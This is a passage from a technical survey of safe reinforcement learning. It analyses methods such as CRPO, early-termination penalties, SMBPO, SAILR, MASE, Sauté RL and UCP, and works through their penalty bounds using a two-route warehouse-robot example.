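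CRPO (constraint-rectified policy optimisation), which Xu, Liang and Lan introduced in 2021, uses no multiplier. Before each update the algorithm estimates the policy's cost. If the estimate exceeds the budget by more than a set tolerance, the next step reduces cost and ignores reward; otherwise it increases reward and ignores cost. For the robot, $p$ would rise to just above 0.4 and then move back and forth by about one step. The large swings disappear because there is no multiplier to overshoot, and the method does not depend on zero duality gap. Its guarantee still applies to a policy drawn at random from those that passed the cost check during training. Like the multiplier methods, CRPO starts correcting only after the estimated cost has gone over the limit, which is a weakness when the agent is learning in the real world.

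## Ending the episode when safety fails

A Lagrangian method subtracts a penalty from the agent's reward for each unit of cost and lets the episode continue. People who train simulated walking robots often use a simpler method, which is to end the episode when the robot falls over. Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021) describe this as a default setting in many such tasks in *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP*. A fallen robot loses the reward it would have earned in its remaining steps, so an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm learns to keep it upright without a separate cost function or a multiplier.

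Ending an episode penalizes an agent only if the agent would have earned positive total reward over the remaining steps. *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example where this condition fails. An agent receives a reward of −1 for every step until the episode ends. Its goal is two steps away, and an unsafe state that also ends the episode is one step away. Reaching the goal earns −2 in total and reaching the unsafe state earns −1, so the best policy is to go straight to the unsafe state.

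Designers therefore add a penalty when a safety failure ends an episode. They can sometimes work out the right size for this penalty before training, although Ray and colleagues objected to fixed penalties on the grounds that no one can.

### How large the penalty has to be

*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) starts with the example of a car approaching a pedestrian. If the car is going too fast, it will hit the pedestrian even if it brakes at once. Thomas and colleagues call a state irrecoverable if failure has not yet happened but every sequence of actions from there leads to it. The agent has to learn to avoid the action that makes failure unavoidable, even though it may keep earning reward for some time after taking that action.

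Their training problem makes each failure state permanent, with a reward of $-C$ at every step from then on. Suppose that failure comes at most $H^*$ steps after a fatal action, and that ordinary rewards lie between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$. At best, a fatal action earns $r_{\max}$ for $H^*$ steps and $-C$ forever after, which gives a discounted total of

$$\frac{r_{\max} - \gamma^{H^*}\,(r_{\max} + C)}{1-\gamma}.$$

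At worst, a safe action earns $r_{\min}$ forever, which is worth $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$. The best fatal outcome is worse than the worst safe one if

$$C > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H^*}} - r_{\max}.$$

For rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound gives these values:

| Longest delay before failure ($H^*$) | Penalty per step must exceed | Same penalty as a single payment |
|---|---|---|
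| 1 step | 0.01 | 1 |
| 10 steps | 0.11 | 11 |
| 100 steps | 1.73 | 173 |
| 500 steps | 151 | about 15,100 |

The bound grows exponentially with the delay, because discounting shrinks a distant penalty relative to the rewards that come before it. The penalty is modest for a car that can stop within ten steps, but very large for a failure that builds up over hundreds of steps, such as slow overheating.

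The derivation's two main premises are that the agent always has a safe action, meaning one from which it can stay safe forever, and that the environment is deterministic, or close to it, so that each action is either safe or fatal. The first premise fails in an irrecoverable state, where every action leads to the penalty and the best the agent can do is delay it.

The second premise can fail when collisions are random. Suppose the warehouse robot has a collision on 1% of long trips and 1.5% of short ones, and the designer subtracts a penalty $K$ for each collision. Before penalties, the short route earns 6 more, but it raises the collision risk by 0.005, so the long route has the higher expected return only if $K$ is above $6/0.005 = 1{,}200$. At that penalty, the long route's expected return is $4 - 12 = -8$. If the robot could also stay at its dock for a reward of 0, staying there would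 be better than taking either route.

Thomas and colleagues outline an extension to random environments, without experiments, but it does not work as written. They want the agent to prefer actions whose lowest achievable failure probability is below some $p$ to actions for which it is $p$ or more. They assume that the riskier actions lead to failure within $H$ steps with probability at least $q$. Their formula for the penalty then divides by $q\gamma^H - p$. They note that $q$ cannot exceed $p$, so the divisor is negative, and no positive penalty satisfies the inequality they started from. The underlying difficulty is that a single penalty can't cleanly separate an action that fails slightly less often than $p$ from one that fails slightly more often.

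### Penalising failures in imagination

An agent can learn from a penalty only after encountering it, even if the penalty is set correctly. SMBPO (safe model-based policy optimisation), an algorithm by Thomas and colleagues, aims to have most of these encounters happen inside a learned model. It trains several neural networks to predict the next state, then starts short imagined runs from states the agent has visited in the real environment. The penalty applies when an imagined run reaches a state that the engineer has listed as unsafe. The algorithm calculates the penalty $C$ from the bound, using the smallest and largest rewards seen so far.

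The supporting theorem assumes a model that predicts a set of possible next states, always including the true one, and an agent that evaluates each action by the worst state in the set. If at least one action has a worst-case value no lower than that of earning $r_{\min}$ forever, the agent's chosen action is safe. In the experiments, Thomas and colleagues averaged over the networks' predictions instead, because taking the worst case seemed too cautious and hindered exploration. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the algorithm they tested, which also collected its first data with a random policy.

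The experiments tested SMBPO on four simulated robots (a hopper, a half-cheetah, an ant and a humanoid) with ten-step imagined runs. SMBPO earned similar or higher rewards than the model-free safety methods, with far fewer violations. The same model-based algorithm with $C = 0$ learned about as fast but failed more often, so the penalty itself reduced failures. Raising $C$ by hand slowed learning and reduced violations further, though not to zero.

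### The smallest sufficient penalty

Nangue Tasse and colleagues allow for randomness from the outset. They want the least severe penalty that makes the best policy minimise the probability of failure, whatever the task rewards are. Their setting has no discounting, and every episode ends in a goal or an unsafe state. The reward for reaching an unsafe state, which replaces the usual reward for that step, must be below

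$$\bar R = \min\Big\{R_{\min},\; (R_{\min} - R_{\max})\,\frac{D}{\kappa}\Big\}.$$

$D$ is the diameter of the environment, the longest expected time that any policy takes to finish an episode from any state. In a longer episode, the agent can gain more reward by accepting a risk, or avoid more negative reward by failing early. The controllability $\kappa$ measures how much the choice of policy affects safety. Each pair of policies has a largest difference, over all starting states, between their probabilities of finishing safely. $\kappa$ is the smallest of these largest differences over all pairs. If the safer policy is only slightly safer, the penalty must be large for that difference to outweigh the reward.

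In the version of the warehouse where both routes are risky, $D$ is 1 and $\kappa$ is 0.005, so the formula gives $-6/0.005 = -1{,}200$. The exact threshold is about −1,178, so the formula is nearly tight. (Read literally, the definition makes $\kappa$ zero whenever two different policies are equally safe, as with two collision-free corridors. Such pairs have to be left out.)

The paper also claims that $\bar R$ is exact, so that any milder penalty makes the best policy unsafe. The original two-route robot is a counterexample. It has $\kappa = 0.5$, for which the formula gives −12. But if a collision replaces the reward of 10 with a reward of $x$, the short route is worth $5 + 0.5x$, which is below 4 when $x < -2$. A penalty of −5 is therefore enough, so the formula gives a sufficient penalty that is sometimes larger than necessary.

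This matters because an oversized penalty slows learning. On a small grid with a lava square, Nangue Tasse and colleagues found that large penalties delayed convergence and small ones led to policies that entered the lava. Since $D$ and $\kappa$ are hard to measure, their algorithm roughly estimates the penalty as the difference between the lowest and highest values the agent has estimated so far. It leaves $\kappa$ out and relies on the estimate growing as the agent fails. In a Safety Gym navigation task where any collision ended the episode, the method failed far less often than a Lagrangian method and constrained policy optimisation, both with a budget of zero, but it earned less reward. The estimated penalty starts at zero, so the earliest collisions receive little or no punishment.

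A third calculation applies when the episode ends before the failure. Zhang and Guo (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction*, train a classifier to estimate the probability that an action leads to an unsafe state, and end the episode once the estimate passes a threshold. They also multiply the estimated risk by a weight and subtract the result from the reward at every step. To derive a sufficient weight, they assume that risk rises linearly before a failure. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, $\gamma = 0.99$, and risk starts at zero 100 steps before the failure, the weight must exceed 5.3 for a threshold of 0.5 and 18.2 for a threshold of 0.9. A higher threshold lets the agent explore further but leaves fewer high-risk steps on which to penalise it. The linear assumption is doubtful for sudden failures. The classifier also needs examples of failure to learn from,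 and Zhang and Guo accept such failures as inevitable in an unknown environment.

### When early termination solves the constrained problem

All of these penalties aim to make failure as unlikely as possible. Sun and colleagues claim that early termination can also solve a constrained Markov decision process with a budget. Their Early Terminated MDP keeps a running total of the cost in each episode. When the total exceeds the budget, the agent moves to a terminal state and receives a reward $r_e$. They state that if $r_e$ is low enough, this unconstrained problem has the same optimal policy and value as the constrained one. If this were true in general, any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm could solve any constrained problem.

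The two-route robot is a counterexample. Its budget is 0.2 and a collision costs 1, so every collision ends the episode. Let $r_e = -K$. If the robot takes the short route with probability $p$, its expected reward is

$$4(1-p) + p(10 - 0.5K) = 4 + (6 - 0.5K)\,p.$$

This is the Lagrangian method's penalized reward with $K$ in place of the multiplier $\lambda$, so no value of $K$ makes the 40% mixture the only optimal policy. When $K$ is above 12, the robot always takes the long route and the optimal value is 4, compared with 6.4 for the constrained problem.

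The claim fails because the constraint changes partway through the paper. Sun and colleagues define the problem with a limit on expected cost, but their proof considers only policies whose actual total cost stays within the budget in a deterministic environment. A deterministic policy in such an environment produces a single trajectory from each starting state, so its expected and actual costs are equal.

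A deterministic environment is not enough, because the policy may still be random. Suppose the short route always scrapes a wall, at a cost of 0.5. Taking it 40% of the time still has an expected cost of 0.2 and earns 6.4, but every short trip exceeds the budget, so a large enough penalty again makes the robot always take the long route.

The equivalence does hold when the cost must stay within the budget with certainty, if some policy can achieve this. It therefore also holds when the budget on expected cost is zero, because a cost that is never negative can average zero only if it is always zero. In these cases early termination also works in finite random environments, but the penalty must be large enough to deter the rarest violation. If the short route led to a collision on one trip in a thousand, the robot would keep taking it unless $K$ exceeded 6,000. When the designer tolerates some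 positive probability of failure, the agent again merely weighs the terminal penalty against the reward.

In their experiments, Sun and colleagues used a shortcut that makes the constraint even stricter. In three navigation tasks with budgets of 25, 50 and 0.1, they set the budget to zero and ended the episode at the first cost. Their agent earned more reward at lower cost than the methods they compared it with. In the simulated car task, it also beat a version that tracked the remaining budget. These results suggest that the tasks can be done well with little or no cost, but they don't show that the shortcut is equivalent to enforcing the original budget. Sun and colleagues describe a case where it fails. If a zone that incurs cost surrounds the starting point and the budget allows one crossing, an agent whose episodes end at the first cost never learns what to do on the other side.

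Early termination can save data, since the agent doesn't learn how to behave in states it should never enter. Sun and colleagues show that it improves the worst-case regret guarantee for deterministic problems in which unsafe states are permanent, by a factor of about 1.7 when 400 of 1,000 states are unsafe. But short episodes keep the agent near its starting point. Standard algorithms tended to get stuck there, so Sun and colleagues gave theirs a recurrent network that summarises the last few steps. In a maze with lava, their algorithm solved the easy version in all ten runs and the hard version in eight, whereas a Lagrangian method solved them in three and one.

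For safe exploration the main weakness is timing. An episode that ends when the robot hits a person ends too late.

### A backup policy and the advantage test

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021) end the episode earlier, when the agent proposes a dangerous action. Their method, SAILR, limits the discounted probability of ever entering an unsafe state. It needs a list of the unsafe states and a backup policy $\mu$ that is unlikely to fail from the starting states. The backup policy can be poor at the task, so one that only brakes is enough.

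The method also needs an estimate $\bar Q(s,a)$ of the probability of failure if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and the backup policy controls everything afterwards. Before the agent acts, SAILR compares this estimate with the corresponding one for handing over immediately:

$$\bar A(s,a) = \bar Q(s,a) - \bar Q(s,\mu).$$

Reinforcement learning researchers call this difference an advantage, although here a positive value means extra danger. If $\bar A(s,a)$ exceeds a threshold $\eta$, the backup policy takes over. Otherwise, the agent takes the proposed action.

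Other methods veto an action when $\bar Q$ itself is too high. Suppose a robot is on an icy ramp where even the backup policy has a 30% chance of failing, and the agent proposes an action with a 31% chance. A rule that vetoes anything above 20% would block every action, including the backup policy's own. With $\eta = 0.02$, SAILR lets the agent continue because the advantage is only 0.01. In general, SAILR doesn't intervene when switching to the backup policy wouldn't help.

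### What the agent trains on

The agent learns in a modified version of the environment. If its proposed action fails the advantage test, the training data record a reward of −1 and a move to a terminal state, where all further rewards are zero. The learner's episode ends there, while the backup policy steers the actual robot to safety. The real and recorded episodes are identical up to that point, so any standard algorithm can use the data.

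A penalty of −1 is enough to deter the agent from triggering interventions, even though it can earn up to 100 when $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards are between 0 and 1. This follows from a property that Wagener and colleagues call partiality, meaning that in every safe state at least one action passes the test. The action with the lowest $\bar Q$ always passes, because it cannot be more dangerous than handing over to the backup policy. A policy that would trigger an intervention can therefore take a permitted action instead, avoiding the penalty and keeping the chance of further reward, which is never negative. So the best policy in the training problem never triggers an intervention, however small the penalty.

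The bound of Thomas and colleagues also supports this. With no delay between the fatal action and the penalty ($H^* = 0$) and a minimum reward of zero, it requires only that $C$ be above zero. When the penalty is for collisions, a robot can gamble on avoiding it, since collisions depend partly on luck. SAILR also removes this difficulty, because its advantage test depends only on the state and the action.

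Partiality can fail if the intervention rule is badly designed. If the agent can reach a state where every action triggers an intervention, it may go there when the rewards along the way outweigh the penalty at the end.

### Guarantees during and after training

Let $\pi'$ be the policy that actually runs during training, with interventions included. Wagener and colleagues prove that its discounted failure probability satisfies

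$$J_c(\pi') \le \bar Q(\beta,\mu) + \frac{\min\{\sigma + \eta,\, 2\gamma\}}{1-\gamma}.$$

The first term is the estimated risk of the backup policy from the starting states. The second accounts for the small risk that each action may add. The number $\sigma$ measures how far $\bar Q$ falls short of being a cautious estimate. It is zero if the risk $\bar Q$ assigns to an action is never lower than the expected risk one step later. When $\sigma$ and $\eta$ are both zero and $\bar Q$ is exact, training is at least as safe as running the backup policy throughout, however bad the learner's proposals are.

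The bound is sensitive to small errors because, with $\gamma = 0.99$, its second term multiplies them by 100. If the backup policy fails 1% of the time and $\sigma = 0$, a threshold of 0.001 gives a bound of 11%, and a threshold of 0.01 gives an uninformative bound above 100%. The bound is just as sensitive to errors in $\bar Q$. If a learned estimate differs from a cautious one by up to 0.001, the bound rises by about 20 percentage points. The actual risk may be far lower than the bound.

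After training, the designer can remove the backup policy. If the learned policy $\hat\pi$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible reward in the training problem, its failure probability is at most the bound above plus $\varepsilon$. This is because every intervention reduces the reward by at least 1, so a policy that loses no more than $\varepsilon$ can trigger interventions with probability at most $\varepsilon$. This requirement is also demanding. A policy that earns 99 where the best earns 100 is excellent by ordinary standards, but $\varepsilon$ is then 1 and the bound guarantees nothing. Raising the penalty from 1 to 10 would divide the last term by ten for the same $\varepsilon$.

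The reward guarantee, for comparison with any other policy $\pi^*$, is

$$J_r(\pi^*) - J_r(\hat\pi) \le \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\,P(\pi^*) + \varepsilon,$$

where $P(\pi^*)$ is the discounted probability that $\pi^*$ would trigger an intervention. SAILR may therefore perform poorly if the best policy often does things that the test forbids.

In the two-route robot example, the short route has an advantage of 0.5 when the long route is the backup policy. If $\eta$ is below 0.5, SAILR blocks the short route every time and the robot earns 4. If $\eta$ is 0.5 or more, the short route always passes the test and the robot takes it on every trip, at an expected cost of 0.5. SAILR again can't produce the 40% mixture, because the test applies to each action separately and can't permit an action on only two trips out of five.

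### How SAILR performed

Wagener and colleagues tested SAILR on two simulated robots. The first earned reward for moving fast around a circle but had to stay inside a region narrower than the circle. Its backup policy was to brake. The second, a half-cheetah, earned reward for running while keeping one of its links within a range of heights. For comparison, they trained constrained policy optimisation, a primal-dual method, and a variant of the primal-dual method that filtered out actions predicted to be unsafe using a learned critic.

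On the first task, all three versions of SAILR earned more reward and had fewer violations during and after training. On the half-cheetah, SAILR had orders of magnitude fewer violations during training than the other methods, and its final reward was comparable to constrained policy optimisation's. Much of the safety came from prior knowledge. Most versions simulated the backup policy in a model of the robot, sometimes with deliberate errors, and a cost based on distance from danger made the interventions more cautious than the theory requires.

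One version for the half-cheetah used a quick rule that intervened if the next action would take the link close to its height limit. This version had no violations in training, but its final policy was consistently unsafe without the backup policy. Wagener and colleagues think the rule probably wasn't partial, because every action may trigger an intervention when the robot is moving fast towards the limit. The agent then has no permitted action to learn. The versions that looked several steps ahead intervened while a safe action was still available, and their final policies were safe. A training record without violations is therefore weak evidence that a policy trained with a shield will be safe without it.

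### An emergency stop

In *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2023) aim for a stricter kind of safety. Their method, MASE, requires the cost of every step to stay below a limit $b_h$, which the agent learns when it reaches step $h$. The limit can change between steps to represent what is left of a budget, so MASE also handles problems where the total cost must stay within that budget with certainty. They exclude limits on expected cost, which they regard as milder.

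The agent doesn't know the cost function in advance, so it maintains an estimate $\hat g(s,a)$ and a margin of error $\Gamma(s,a)$. The method assumes that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true cost is within $\Gamma(s,a)$ of the estimate for all states and actions at once. The agent may take an action only if $\hat g(s,a) + \Gamma(s,a) \le b_h$. If the limit $b_h$ is 0.3, the agent can't take an action with an estimated cost of 0.1 and a margin of 0.4, although the true cost may well be within the limit. More data shrink the margin and allow the agent to take more actions.

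Sometimes the agent arrives in a state $s'$ where no action qualifies. It then performs an emergency stop, which ends the episode and returns it to the start. The action that led there receives the reward

$$-\frac{k}{\min_{a}\Gamma(s',a)},$$

where $k$ is a positive constant. This penalty grows as the uncertainty shrinks. With $k = 1$, a stop costs 2 when the smallest margin is 0.5 and 20 when it is 0.05. Early in training many stops are false alarms, and a heavy penalty would teach the agent to avoid places that are in fact safe. Later a stop probably means that every available action really would break the limit. MASE also recalculates old penalties in its stored data as the margins change.

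MASE applies the penalty before any violation, whereas the Early Terminated MDP applies it afterwards. One version of MASE estimates costs with generalised linear models and has guarantees for both safety and reward. The other combines deep reinforcement learning with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose predictions come with error margins. Wachi and colleagues report that MASE outperformed earlier methods in grid worlds and Safety Gym with no violations, even during training.

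MASE depends on the assumption that the agent can stop in any state and return to the start with certainty and without harm. Few physical systems allow this. A drone that cuts its motors falls, and a car at motorway speed needs a hundred metres or so to stop. By the time the set of permitted actions is empty, the car may already be in one of the irrecoverable states that Thomas and colleagues describe. MASE looks only one step ahead when it chooses an action, so it relies on the stop to protect the agent from later dangers.

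Wachi and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that people can usually intervene when a system needs help, and that safety is worth the interruption. That is reasonable for a robot arm with an operator beside it. They concede that human help may be too expensive in hazardous places, where the agent would have to learn its own way back to the start. They leave that problem for future work. Nobody can retrieve a Mars rover, though their introduction uses Mars rovers as an example of systems that need this level of safety.

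SAILR requires less because its backup policy has to be safe only from the starting states, and the advantage test keeps the agent from going far beyond what that policy can handle. SOOPER, a later method, also relies on a fallback policy rather than a universal stop. Someone still has to supply the policy and an estimate of its risk that is accurate enough for the test to be meaningful.

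## Carrying the remaining budget in the state

SAILR's advantage test allows or blocks an action according to the robot's current state, regardless of what happened earlier in the episode. But if the constraint limits total cost, the right action can depend on how much cost the agent has already incurred. For example, a robot that is allowed one collision can take a risky path at a fork if it hasn't collided yet, but must avoid that path if it has.

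The remedy is to make the unspent budget part of the state. In *Sauté RL* ("Sauté" is short for "safety augmented"), Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) adapted this idea from control theory, where engineers had used it for systems with known dynamics. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues had put the multiplier in the state, but the unspent budget is easier to interpret and the designer can set its starting value directly.

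### The enlarged problem

Let $z_t$ be the budget remaining at the start of step $t$, and $c_t$ the cost of that step. The episode begins with $z_1 = d$, and after each step

$$z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - c_t}{\gamma_c},$$

where $\gamma_c$ is the discount factor for cost. Without discounting, $\gamma_c = 1$ and the rule is plain subtraction. With discounting, later costs count for less, so the same unspent budget covers more of them, and the division accounts for this.

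The agent receives its usual reward while the budget lasts and a penalty at every step afterwards:

$$\tilde r_t = \begin{cases} r(s_t,a_t) & \text{if } z_{t+1} \ge 0,\\ -n & \text{if } z_{t+1} < 0. \end{cases}$$

*Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (Moghimi and Ávila Pires, 2026) uses this form of the rule. The original formula checks the budget before the step, so it would miss a violation on the last step of a finite episode. The difference matters little in an endless episode.

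The result is an ordinary Markov decision process with states $(s,z)$. The next $s$ depends on the current state and action, as before. The next $z$ depends on the current $z$ and the cost just incurred, so the agent needs no other record of the past. The reward depends on the same quantities, and no separate constraint remains. Because costs are never negative, an exhausted budget never recovers, so checking the budget at every step is the same as checking the total at the end.

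If $n$ were infinite, any chance of a violation would make a policy's average reward minus infinity. A policy with a finite average therefore stays within the budget with probability 1, and the best such policy solves the problem in which the constraint must hold with probability 1. An implementation has to use a finite $n$. Standard algorithms rely on the Bellman equation, which relates the value of a state to the values of the states that follow it. Sootla and colleagues prove that this equation holds for every finite $n$ and that the optimal values converge to those of the infinite-penalty problem as $n$ grows. The proof assumes bounded rewards, a closed and bounded set of actions, and transition probabilities that vary continuously.

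In practice, the programmer writes a wrapper around the environment that tracks $z$ and changes the reward. The learning algorithm stays the same.

### Two trips with at most one collision

Suppose the warehouse robot makes two trips per episode and must never have more than one collision in total. As before, the long route earns a reward of 4, and the short route earns 10 but leads to a collision on half of the trips. The budget is $d = 1$, without discounting.

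The solution works backwards from the second trip. If the robot still has its full budget, it can take the short route safely, because even a collision would only bring the total to 1. This earns 10. If it has already had a collision, it must take the long route and earns 4. On the first trip the short route is always permissible, so the robot takes it and earns

$$10 + 0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 4 = 17.$$

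A policy that depends on the trip number but not the remaining budget can't do this. Because it can't respond to a collision on the first trip, any chance of taking the short route twice brings some chance of two collisions. So it can take the short route only once, and earns 14.

With a limit of 1 on the expected number of collisions, the robot could take the short route both times and earn 20.

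| Policy | Average reward | Expected collisions | Episodes with two collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short route once | 14 | 0.5 | none |
| Short route, then again only if no collision | 17 | 0.75 | none |
| Short route twice | 20 | 1 | 25% |

A policy whose cost never exceeds the budget also has an average cost within the budget, so the certain constraint implies the expected-cost constraint. The converse is false, as the last row shows. Here the stricter constraint lowers the best reward from 20 to 17.

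### The penalty and the larger state space

The designer has to choose the penalty $n$. On the second trip, with no budget left, the long route is worth 4 and the short route is worth $5 - 0.5n$, so any $n$ above 2 makes the long route better. As with early termination, rarer failures need a larger penalty, so a designer who doesn't know how rare they are can't calculate a large enough $n$.

Very large numbers can also cause problems. Sootla and colleagues tried values from 0 to 100,000 on a simulated double pendulum with a budget of 40. The average task score was highest at 1,000, reaching 84, compared with 72 at 10 and 76 at 100,000. The largest values also produced more outlying episodes, which they attribute to numerical problems, since the ordinary task costs were between 0 and 1. They consider the differences small.

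The state gains one dimension for each constraint, so the agent must learn to act at many budget levels in each place. A Lagrangian method may therefore need less data, as Sootla and colleagues acknowledge. Discounting makes the added dimension harder to learn because an untouched budget grows over time, by a factor of about 23,000 over 1,000 steps when $\gamma_c = 0.99$. Sootla and colleagues set $\gamma_c = 1$ for Sauté RL in their experiments. Moghimi and Ávila Pires found that a discounted running total did substantially worse than an undiscounted one in their method.

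An agent that usually spends little also has few chances to learn what to do when its budget is almost gone. The penalty for overspending is $-n$ whether the agent exceeds its budget by 1 or by 100, so the agent learns little about how to make a violation smaller. Moghimi and Ávila Pires take this objection to the fixed penalty from Jiang and colleagues, who proposed in 2024 to make the penalty proportional to the total cost of any episode that goes over budget.

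Sauté RL does not protect the agent during training. The two-trip robot receives its first penalty only after two collisions in one episode. SOOPER also keeps a running total of cost, but has a fallback policy to protect the agent during training.

There may also be no policy that stays within the budget in every episode. Sootla and colleagues fixed the hazard's position in their Safety Gym tests because random layouts might have made some episodes impossible to complete within the budget.

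### How Sauté RL performed

In one of these tests, a simulated robot had to reach a goal next to a hazard, with a cost budget of 20. An agent trained with TRPO and a learned multiplier had an average cost of 19.2, but at least one episode in ten had a cost of 52 or more. Sauté TRPO had an average cost of 0.19, and at least 99% of its episodes had no cost. Its average reward was 2.77, compared with 2.96 for the multiplier method. These figures come from training data.

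The test shows that average cost can be a poor guide to the cost of individual episodes, but it isn't evidence that the multiplier method failed to meet its constraint on expected cost. An agent trained on reward alone had an average cost of 16.2, so that constraint hardly restricted any agent. Sauté TRPO left almost all of its budget unused, yet a few of its episodes in separate evaluations exceeded the budget. The probability-1 guarantee applies to the ideal problem, whose solution a trained neural network only approximates.

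Sootla and colleagues also removed the remaining budget from the state while keeping the penalty. On the double pendulum, the agent then used much less of its budget and performed the task considerably worse. The change did little harm on a single pendulum, where every episode began in nearly the same position, so the remaining budget at any given step was about the same each time.

Since the budget is part of the starting state, a designer can change it after training. A double-pendulum policy trained for a budget of 60 did about as well at 40 and 80 as policies trained for those budgets, but it sometimes exceeded the budget. Drawing a new budget between 5 and 100 for each training episode improved compliance.

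### Raising the budget during training

In *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) noticed that agents with smaller budgets had smaller bursts of cost early in training. To reduce violations during training, they proposed a method called Simmer, which starts with a small budget and raises it gradually.

One version follows a planned schedule and corrects it with a proportional-integral controller, which responds to the latest and accumulated errors. The controller lowers the budget if recent costs are too high. The other version uses a small Q-learning algorithm to choose whether to raise, keep or lower the budget after each round of training. On a constrained pendulum task, after an initial burst of violations, both had far fewer than plain Sauté training. The controller did better, but it needs a reasonable schedule to start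 from.

On six Safety Gym tasks with a limit on average cost, the multiplier method of Stooke and colleagues was combined with a simple schedule that raised the budget from 10 to 25 in steps of 5. The schedule reduced cost per step over the whole of training by 22% to 30%. Final rewards were similar in most tasks, though in one they fell from 27.5 to 24.0.

Most of that reduction probably comes from the schedule. Its four budgets average 17.5 per episode of 1,000 steps. On the main navigation task, the agent's cost was 17.7 per 1,000 steps, compared with 25.1 for the agent with a constant budget of 25. Simmer seems to have kept the average cost near a lower budget for much of training, but it didn't prevent the initial burst of violations, which Sootla and colleagues call inevitable without further assumptions about the environment. They offer no provable safety guarantee.

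They also argue that an agent needs to see its remaining budget when the constraint limits only average cost, but in that case the linear programme already provides an optimal policy that depends only on the original state, plus the step number if episodes have a fixed length. Their example is a robot with two safe paths that cross in a hazardous area. If the robot switches paths at the crossing, it may incur the costly part of both, so it needs to know which path it came by. This reasoning is right for a constraint that must hold with certainty.

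Any benefit must then come from easier learning. On the pendulum, a multiplier method with default settings had trouble converging until Sootla and colleagues added the remaining budget to the state. Its average cost then almost never exceeded the limit. They suggest that when costs are rare, the budget serves as a continual warning of a violation that the agent would otherwise learn about only after the episode.

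### Penalising only the excess

Moghimi and Ávila Pires keep the budget in the state but leave the reward alone. Their method, UCP, trains one network to predict the distribution of total cost $C$ and another to predict reward. For a budget $b$, the constraint is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C - b,\,0)\big] \le 0.$$

The excess is never negative, so its average is zero only if the cost stays within the budget with probability 1. Unlike Sauté RL's flat penalty, the excess grows with the size of the violation. UCP adjusts a multiplier for each starting budget and allows a small average excess, because no policy can bring the average strictly below zero. UCP builds on a 2025 result that dynamic programming can optimise objectives of this kind once the state includes the running total.

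They tested several versions on a simulated car in Safety Gym with a budget of 25:

| Constraint and training | Reward | Average cost | Episodes over budget | Average cost of those episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excess cost, random budgets (UCP) | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9.4% | 31.4 |
| Excess cost, fixed budget | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% | 33.3 |
| Average cost, fixed budget in the state | 36.8 | 21.1 | 32.6% | 53.6 |
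| Average cost, no budget in the state | 36.7 | 19.2 | 29.2% | 48.1 |

Penalising the excess made violations rarer and smaller but reduced reward somewhat. Even so, UCP exceeded the budget in almost one episode in ten. The last two rows are nearly the same, so including the remaining budget in the state helped little here when the constraint was on average cost, although it did help when the budget was zero.

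### Other uses of the running total

A running total can also help with limits on long-run average cost. Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, consider an agent that runs for $T$ steps without a reset. Their $z$ is the amount by which its cost so far exceeds its allowance, and the reward for moving from $z$ to $z'$ is

$$\tilde r = r + \Phi(z) - \Phi(z').$$

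The function $\Phi$ is zero while the agent is within its allowance. Above that, it curves upwards and then becomes a straight line, so the penalty for each additional unit of excess grows until it reaches a fixed maximum. When the rewards are summed, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the total reward minus $\Phi$ of the final excess.

The weight on cost changes with the state, but the reward function never changes, which avoids a difficulty in the analysis of multiplier methods. Yu and colleagues prove that regret and total violation both grow like $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic and problem-dependent factors. They believe theirs is the first computationally efficient algorithm with such bounds for a broad class of finite problems. The algorithm assumes that the reward and cost functions are known, and it lets costs below the limit in some periods offset violations in others. Planning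 also takes a lot of computation. For 10,000 steps, the planner may have to consider about four million values of $z$ for every original state.

*Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) applies the idea to offline learning, where the agent learns only from a fixed set of past data. It identifies the combinations of state and remaining budget from which the agent can still meet the constraint. In the two-trip example, the robot can start the second trip with no budget left because the long route is open. If that route were closed, the robot would need its full budget for the second trip, so it would have to avoid the short route on the first.

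For agents that work on a task over many turns, *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) includes the starting and remaining budgets in the text the agent reads. The program subtracts the actual cost after each turn, so the agent can consider both how much budget is left and what fraction of the original that is.

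## Pessimism about cost and optimism about reward

Even when an agent's state includes its remaining budget, the cost of an untried action is unknown. To stay within the budget from the first episode, the agent needs an upper limit on a policy's cost that is reliable even with little data. In problems with finitely many states and actions, it can calculate such limits by counting how often it has tried each action in each state.

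### Plausible models from visit counts

Suppose the warehouse robot has taken the short route $n$ times and had a collision on half of those trips. Its estimate of the collision probability is 0.5. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, states that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true value lies within

$$b = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the estimate. With $\delta = 0.05$, eight trips bring the error $b$ just below 0.5, which rules out almost nothing, since every probability lies within 0.5 of 0.5. An error of 0.1 takes 185 trips. Halving the error always takes four times as many trips.

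In a larger problem, the agent tracks the average reward and average cost of every action in every state, and how often each next state followed. Each of these numbers has an interval. The plausible models are all the environments whose rewards, costs and transition probabilities lie inside their intervals.

The intervals all have to be right at the same time, in every episode, so each one must be somewhat wider than Hoeffding's inequality requires for a single number. Liu and colleagues use the width

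$$\beta(s,a) = \sqrt{\frac{Z}{n(s,a)}}, \qquad Z = \ln\frac{16\,S^2AHK}{\delta},$$

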